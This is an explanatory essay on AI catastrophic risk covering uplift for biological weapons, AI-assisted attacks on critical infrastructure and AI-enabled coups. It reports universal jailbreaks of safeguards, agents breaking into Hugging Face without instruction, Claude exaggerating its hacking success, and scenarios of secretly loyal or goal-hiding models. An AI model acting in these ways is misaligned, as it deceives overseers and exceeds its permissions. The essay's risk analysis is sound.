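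Two studies from 2024 included a control group. The research organisation RAND divided 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and AI into teams, which were randomly assigned to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The chatbot teams' plans did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half with biology doctorates and half undergraduates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Chance could explain the differences in both studies, but this does not show that AI had no effect, particularly in a study of 45 people. The models tested are also long out of date.

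Models have since done very well on tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, which asks about problems that come up in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. The virologists could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. Their score is low partly because of how the test is marked. A right answer has to pick out every true statement from a list, so even if the list has only four statements, a random guess would be right one time in 16.

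A model's test score does not measure what a person can do with the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, obtained a closer measure by giving the tests to 57 biology novices. The study used eight sets of tasks that involved no laboratory work, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and working with the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each under one condition.

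Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online, but these weaknesses could not easily account for such a large effect. More surprisingly, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some novices were apparently making the answers worse.

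Anthropic ran its own planning trials before releasing its models. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in its trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as notable, and say it contributed to the company's 2025 decision to put Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter safety designation. They also say that previous uplift trials had very few participants, sometimes only 8 to 10. In groups that small, one or two talented people can account for most of the measured uplift.

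The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute also found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the success rate depends on how many people would succeed without AI. If 10% would, the rate rises to about 34%. If half would, it rises to about 82%. The institute scored protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing, and checked the scale by trying some protocols in a real laboratory. That check shows that such instructions can work when trained people follow them, but not whether the people who wrote them could carry them out.

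### At the laboratory bench

Few studies have tested whether AI helps people make biological weapons, because such trials are "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" (*BioTIER*, 2026). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. They tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it, and experts had helped anyone who got stuck. In preliminary runs, a different version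 of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

The largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks resembling those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received no instructions and had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed.

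The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6%).

This is good evidence that AI does not have a dramatic effect, but it does little to rule out a modest one. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

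The other results slightly favour AI. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, so AI seems to have helped people get started and keep going even when they didn't finish.

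Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a moderate hindrance to a substantial help. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished. Their estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, with a similarly wide interval, whereas gains of 1.4 at three successive stages would come to about 2.7 if they multiplied.

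The set-up made the work easier than making a real weapon in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, build a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than usual. But they also could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which made the work harder, and they had only eight weeks, whereas Aum's scientists had years.

The models also dated from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the study ended. Companies have since released several more capable models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

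No public laboratory trial of comparable size has yet tested newer models. The AI company Reflection describes a later but much smaller exercise in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, without knowing which, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and assessors looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Because the exercise compared two models, it is also better evidence of whether Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers than of what either adds to a search engine. The exercise involved no laboratory work, but the company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

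### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing something and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced biologist can see at a glance that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, but written instructions may mention "healthy cells" without explaining how to recognize them.

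Peppin and colleagues rely heavily on the argument that getting information is an early stage of making a biological weapon, and that the later stages need trained people, equipment and organisation that a chatbot cannot supply. They quote veterans of the Soviet biological weapons programme on how complicated it is to produce a new strain, even with a state's resources. They concluded in 2024 that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate one, but warned readers not to take this as dismissing the risk.

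Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that building such weapons requires tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They argue that language models can put into words what such a project needs to succeed. They also asked three models from 2024 how to recover a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

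Neither half of this reply is conclusive. In the Norwegian case, one determined amateur succeeded at chemistry, but Aum's factory never worked properly although the group had a trained chemist. The conversations with the models show that the instructions were available, but no beginner then tried to follow them. The trial by Hong and colleagues put beginners in a laboratory, and its results don't clearly support either side.

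Researchers had assumed that beginners would find it difficult to grow cells, because it takes sterile technique and a trained eye. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it, as Brent and McKelvey's argument would predict. The DNA task went badly because it required exact information about sequences and supplies, which the models often got wrong. People with AI requested their materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because beginners could not easily spot the errors. Inaccurate information has little to do with manual skill, and better models may remove this obstacle.

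Other difficulties came from how people used the models. Experts write test questions in the correct technical terms, but beginners have to work out what to ask. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a written description.

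It is unclear how much practice with AI would help. In internal studies by the UK AI Security Institute, novices who used AI more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. Where the relationship does exist, it might only mean that motivated people both ask more questions and work harder.

Automation could reduce an attacker's need for hands-on laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, and leading models match or exceed experts on it. In a real laboratory, one of OpenAI's smaller models wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. A lone attacker is unlikely to own such a robot. Chan and colleagues think organised groups are better placed than individuals to act on a model's output, because they can pool skills and equipment.

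### Design tools

The chatbot studies concern how many people could make biological agents that already exist. Biological design tools might help people create agents worse than any found in nature, and the people best placed to use these tools are already experts.

AI tools for biological design have advanced quickly. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. Phages can't infect people, but the result showed that AI can design a whole working virus, not just a single protein. According to Chan and colleagues, as of September 2026 nobody had published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

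A pathogen capable of causing a catastrophe would probably need several properties at once, such as spreading well and causing severe disease, and an AI-generated sequence that looks new may have none of them. One analysis found that Evo 2's viable phages were close to known ones. Peppin and colleagues add that good biological data is expensive to produce and often proprietary, so biological AI tools may improve less predictably than chatbots have. They also doubt that the tools are much use to anyone without advanced skills.

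AI-enabled biological tools could be harder to control than chatbots. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries. Its compilers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. The restored ability was modest, but leaving data out of an open model protects only against people who can't train it on that data themselves.

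If chatbots and agents become able to run design tools for people who don't understand them, the need for expertise will be a weaker safeguard. Sandbrink worried about this combination in 2023, and the laboratory trials of chatbots did not measure it.

### What developers have found and stopped

Developers have become more worried over time. In 2024 Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3. Later that year OpenAI said that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but still rated the risk as limited, partly because a model could not replace hands-on skill. In 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter designation to Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can check only part of this because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and the results of safety assessments stays confidential to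 prevent misuse.

Chatbot safeguards have improved but are still unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute asked experts to find a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse, for each of two leading systems released six months apart. For biological requests, the experts took ten minutes to find one for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. But the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Ordinary users may not need one, since 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the safeguards.

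In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the report included five cases between December and August of activity that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances dangerous viruses to study them. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence of significant research connected to "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its access controls, but did not present them as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

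Unlike the beginners in the trials, a state laboratory already has trained staff and equipment, so AI may improve its chances by a smaller proportion. But Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more there in absolute terms. A trial showing little benefit for novices is therefore little reason to worry less about governments.

The cases are less clear as evidence of malice. *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that there is no longer any question whether people would try. It describes Anthropic's detection and disruption of the activity as encouraging, but also quotes the company's warning that beneficial and harmful biology are often difficult to tell apart. Gain-of-function research, for example, has legitimate, if controversial, purposes. The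 five cases show that people with worrying connections wanted AI's help, but they don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. They also can't show how many attempts Anthropic missed.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

If AI makes the knowledge needed for biological weapons easier to get, physical barriers become more important. The main proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order for researchers turn a sequence on a computer into a molecule. A company that screens its orders can refuse to make a dangerous sequence for someone with no good reason to have it. Sandbrink called for universal screening in 2023.

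The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* explains that many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily. However, one careless supplier can undermine a voluntary system. In June 2026 an open letter asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. According to Quartz (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did scientists, national security officials and executives of companies that make synthetic DNA. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, also signed and called screening a practical way to reduce a growing risk.

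The letter is more cautious than some of the coverage. According to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, the executives warn that AI is making bioweapons "too easy" to design and create. In the letter itself, as quoted in The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, they describe "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers will "meaningfully erode". That is a forecast, and the laboratory results are compatible with it.

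DNA manufacturers joined AI executives in asking for regulation of the manufacturers' own industry, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Sayash Kapoor also signed. He co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and has argued for demanding evidence of marginal risk before restricting open models. His support for screening is consistent with that position, because screening would be useful even against an attacker who learned from a textbook, however much or little chatbots help.

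Screening DNA orders would do less to stop a state that can make its own DNA. Existing systems also rely heavily on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that design tools may produce sequences that do the same harm without looking similar. AI agents have already outperformed the median expert on a computer-based test of evading such checks. Suppliers would need to predict what a sequence does, not just what it resembles, which is harder, though AI may help them too.

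## Whether AI-assisted cyberattacks could bring down vital services

Anyone making a biological weapon eventually has to work in a laboratory, where chatbots have so far been of limited help. A cyberattack happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out much of it instead of just advising a person. It is therefore fairly easy to show that AI helps hackers, but harder to estimate how much damage they could do with it.

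Most break-ins begin with a flaw in some software or a poorly protected login. Finding a new flaw has often taken a skilled person days or weeks, and AI makes it much less work. Once inside, the attacker has to explore the network, collect passwords and reach the machines that matter, and AI agents can do more and more of this unaided. Each attack then takes less of a person's time, so one attacker can target many organisations at once.

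Stealing data this way would not kill many people. To cause a catastrophe, the attackers would have to reach industrial control systems, which run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. They would have to disable many sites at about the same time, because engineers and supplies can come from elsewhere if only one region is affected. Repairs would also have to take so long that people began dying for lack of clean water, medicine and heating.

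### Tests on simulated networks

Until April 2026, no model had finished the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, a newer version finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

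A second simulation, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to vital services. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, although it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts.

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In a year, the tasks would become nearly three times as long at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5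 then did better than either trend predicted. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

All these figures are rough. AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so these tasks can't show where it would start to fail.

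The simulated networks are also easier targets than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network and faces no defenders and no consequences for setting off alarms. If a model succeeds three times in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 46% (0.3 ÷ 0.65). AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

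The security company Irregular tests models on real software without planting any flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes work Irregular did with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a common browser, though the browser attack worked only because the testers had switched off one of the usual protections. It solved none of the hardest challenges and did not break into any fully hardened target. This is less reassuring for a small water company than for a bank, because few small water companies are fully hardened. Real companies can also be vulnerable. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

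Another security company, Frenos, tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models did so in 18% to 32%. The strongest open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded 36% of the time. The models received information about their targets and did not carry out the attacks. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or work out why the results varied so much.

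### How attackers have used AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on organisations in several countries. Anthropic said that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the agent explored networks, stole login details and moved between machines, making many decisions without waiting for instructions. People chose the overall strategy and directed the final download of stolen data.

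Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as it sounded, partly because Anthropic had published few technical details that others could check. The percentage of the work done by AI is also hard to interpret, because an agent might carry out thousands of routine steps while a person makes the few decisions on which the attack depends. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by claiming to have found passwords that did not work, and that only a few of roughly 30 attempted intrusions succeeded.

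Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score based on the user's intentions and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. But only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a high-risk user, while 69% used it to prepare tools such as malware.

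The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the increase. The score also doesn't measure how much Claude helped these people, because nobody knows what they would have achieved without it.

In February 2026, the security company Gambit Security said that a hacker had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies and steal about 150 gigabytes of data. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a break-in. The same month, OpenAI published case studies of misuse in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which found that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different parts of an operation. A ban by one company may therefore have little effect, because the attacker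 can switch to another company's model.

People still seem to run nearly all real attacks. None of the attacks examined by researchers at the security firm Orange Cyberdefense was fully automated, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which relays a Financial Times analysis. The firm counted about 1,500 cases of online extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, but the rise began before AI tools were widespread.

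British figures don't show a clear surge in severe attacks. In 2025 the NCSC classed nearly half of the incidents it had handled over the previous year as nationally significant, according to Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025). In the year to August 2026 the share was 24%, or 80 of the 337 incidents that needed its help, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, so the drop is weak evidence of an improvement. But it doesn't fit well with the idea that better models have already made severe attacks routine. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 was mainly about how quickly the situation could change.

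### Attacks on physical equipment

In August 2026 five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves, pumps and other machinery. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They also said AI dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write such programs.

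*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes other attacks that summer that did disrupt services. Some changed the water pressure in some American towns, where officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. Hackers reportedly backed by Iran also forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, though this did not affect the country's wider electricity supply. Experts told Sabin that AI was saving attackers time and effort rather than giving them new ways in.

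Attackers can often break in using old methods. In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, Hammer describes how attackers in 2023 reached an internet-connected controller at a Pennsylvania water station whose owners had never changed the default password. The operators disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. According to Hammer, no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid or sent contaminated water to American taps.

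A cyberattack on French supermarkets is a better example of an attack on many sites at once. In October 2026 attackers remotely triggered the defrost function on refrigerators at hundreds of shops, spoiling fresh food (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). The economy minister said about 700 food distribution centres were affected (Yeni Şafak, *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*). Many sites used controllers from the same few manufacturers, so the attackers could repeat much the same method at each one.

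It is not known whether the attackers used AI. A security engineer told Anadolu that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*, citing Politico Europe, reports that specialists thought traditional methods were more likely. But the security firm Claroty said it had reproduced flaws in one manufacturer's equipment in 28 minutes for $6. If an attack is already easy, AI adds little to the risk at that target, though it could add much more by helping attackers find thousands of other easy targets.

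A similar attack on 2 November hit shops in Belgium, Ireland and other countries, and again nobody knows who was responsible. According to Libnanews' *Cyberattacks*, Carrefour said the attack slightly affected 15 of its roughly 700 Belgian shops, all of which stayed open. An Irish chain soon restocked its shelves. The attackers reached physical equipment at many sites at once, but repairs were fast, so the attacks came nowhere near causing a famine.

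Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a lecture reported by Computer Weekly that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on the country's critical infrastructure. The NCSC expects AI tools to let a wider range of groups break into systems, and these groups may not share governments' reasons for restraint.

### Whether defenders can fix flaws in time

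AI also helps defenders find flaws. Over two weeks, UK AISI staff used frontier models to look for flaws in a test version of their own research platform, and fixed several real ones. In August 2026, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Some had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, according to Adevărul. A large enough search could make software safer if everyone installs the fixes.

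Installing security fixes everywhere can take a long time. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the worm spread around the world in May 2017. To update some refrigeration systems, a technician has to plug a USB stick into every device, the engineer told Anadolu. After the PHP discoveries, the NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, but the organisations it warned may not have fixed the problem.

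Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it repairs. YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) reports that Google found an AI system doing this unaided. Suppose attackers need 60 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and a utility needs 90 days to install the fix. The utility is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days and installation still takes 90, the exposure grows to 85 days.

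Utilities can't install every update at once, because they may have to interrupt a service to update its equipment, and a faulty update can itself disrupt the service. US officials have linked rushed updates to recent outages in Microsoft services, American air traffic and an internal network at the National Security Agency, according to Adevărul.

The NCSC thinks it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on British power stations, airports and hospitals. These attacks lock a victim's computers until it pays. Horne blames weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long", such as obsolete systems they keep to save money. Many of the remedies are therefore ordinary and would be worth paying for even if AI stopped improving.

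### From costly to existential

Some of the most serious cyberattacks on record took place before capable chatbots existed:

| Attack | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity | Engineers restored it within about six hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | About a fifth of the city lost electricity | Power returned after about an hour |
| WannaCry, 2017 | The worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals | A researcher largely stopped its spread the same day, and hospitals recovered within about a week |
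| NotPetya, 2017 | Malware aimed at Ukraine spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion of damage, by a US estimate | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt most of its network in about ten days, while some other firms took months |

The victims recovered partly because they had alternatives to the computers they had lost. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers drove to substations and operated the switches by hand. Luck also helped. WannaCry slowed because a researcher registered a web address without knowing that it worked as an off switch. Maersk recovered a crucial copy of its network data from an office in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the malware could reach it.

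None of these attackers seems to have been trying to kill as many people as possible. WannaCry was ransomware, and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid were limited and caused only brief blackouts. We can therefore infer less from these cases about what a group like Aum Shinrikyo would do with the same access.

A much larger attack is possible. Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?* cites a GovAI scenario in which one cyberattack cuts off power to 100 million Americans for a week and costs $100 billion. GovAI considers smaller attacks more likely. The US grid is divided into several large regions, which makes a nationwide blackout harder to cause. A week without power would kill some people, particularly in winter or in hospitals whose generators failed. The financial loss would be about 0.3% of annual US GDP.

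Lasting damage would probably require attackers to destroy equipment, not just switch it off. Stuxnet, malware that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, did this on a small scale around 2010, when it wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran. Large electrical transformers can take more than a year to replace, so destroying hundreds of them would be far worse than anything in the table. AI could also let a small group keep attacking while engineers made repairs, where previously the attackers would have needed a large team. But the engineers could disconnect equipment and run some of it by hand, as others did in Ukraine and Pennsylvania, and an AI agent can't attack a switch that has no computer attached.

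Even the loss of electricity across most of the world would probably not cause extinction by itself, since roughly 700 million people already live without it. People in modern cities depend on pumped water and on food from far away, however, and an enormous number of them would die before they could adapt. That would be a global catastrophe, and societies might conceivably never rebuild. But to prevent rebuilding, the attackers would have to keep blocking repairs in many countries for years, including in places with few computers left to attack.

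## How AI could help a small group seize power and keep it

A group that seizes power usually wants farms and power stations to keep running under its control, whereas terrorists would cause a catastrophe by killing people or destroying things that people need. The group's rule could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. A tyranny that nobody could ever end would destroy what the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), calls humanity's long-term potential, because no later generation could choose a better way to live.

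*Stable totalitarianism* defines its title as a hypothetical totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. Past tyrannies have been much shorter. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union about 70. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and he made the estimate long before modern AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons could soon make such a regime possible, but that it is less likely than some other global catastrophes.

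### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing these people.

Refusal to obey orders has never been a perfect safeguard. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey, but the next official in line carried out the order. Soldiers' loyalties seem to matter more. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

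A small force can carry out a coup if nobody else intervenes. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Plotters often succeed by convincing other officers that they have already won. A group could therefore use AI to seize power long before machines had replaced most soldiers.

Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that would be better than top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of such a system. They get this range by dividing the company's likely computing power (10²³ operations a second) by estimates of what a human brain uses (10¹³ to 10¹⁷). The estimate assumes that AI will need about as much computation as a brain to do the same work, but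 nobody knows whether it will.

### From loyal machines to a coup

Armies and governments could adopt AI systems that obey one leader above all, even if nobody plotted it. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. The omission doesn't matter until the head of state gives an illegal order. It may also be hard to fix, because commanders may not want robots that decide for themselves which orders are legal.

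Other systems could have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could make its successors loyal to him too, and an army might eventually buy one of these systems. Once AI did most of the company's research, he would need few or no human accomplices.

Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though Davidson and colleagues say that such deception is still basic and easy to discover. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Outsiders' ability to detect a secret loyalty may therefore depend on how much access the company gives them.

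A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. In a scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to gain power for themselves.

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to turn these advantages into military force, and suggest safeguards against each:

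| Route to a coup | How the group gets its force | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys one leader, even when the orders are illegal | No single person commands enough AI systems to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Military AI secretly serves someone outside the chain of command | The army uses AI from several independent developers |
| Hacking | A group with much better hacking AI takes over some military systems and disables others | Defenders use the best hacking AI first, to secure those systems |
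| Secret build-up | AI designs weapons and robots make them, with no workers to raise the alarm | Several government bodies oversee weapons development |

The secret build-up is the only one that doesn't require the army to have widely adopted autonomous weapons.

AI could also help with older methods. Elected leaders in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland weakened the checks on their power without AI. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and with cheap AI labour a leader could enforce minor laws against every opponent. If officers all relied on the same AI adviser, plotters could hack it and use it to tell each of them that the rest of the army supported the coup.

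These scenarios describe how a coup could happen without estimating its likelihood. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many powerful people would try to seize power. They suspect many would try only if an easy opportunity arose, which is one reason they expect even imperfect safeguards to help.

### How the regime could stay in power

After a coup, people might strike or protest. Strikes work because employers need workers, so they would have much less effect if machines could do the work. AI could also detect signs of organised opposition and direct robots to break it up. The ruler could use AI to replace the allies who had helped with the coup, and would then no longer need to bargain with anyone.

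Most dictatorships also face trouble when the dictator dies. Caplan points out in a 2005 Econlib post that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's. The same party stayed in power in both countries, but the new leaders wanted different things. An AI system could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, with no human heir to change them. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely.

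### Evidence on surveillance

Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, so research can test only parts of the argument. The best evidence on surveillance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition technology, using records of 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts (as reported in ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*).

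When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in areas where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI that other parts of the government had bought made no such difference.

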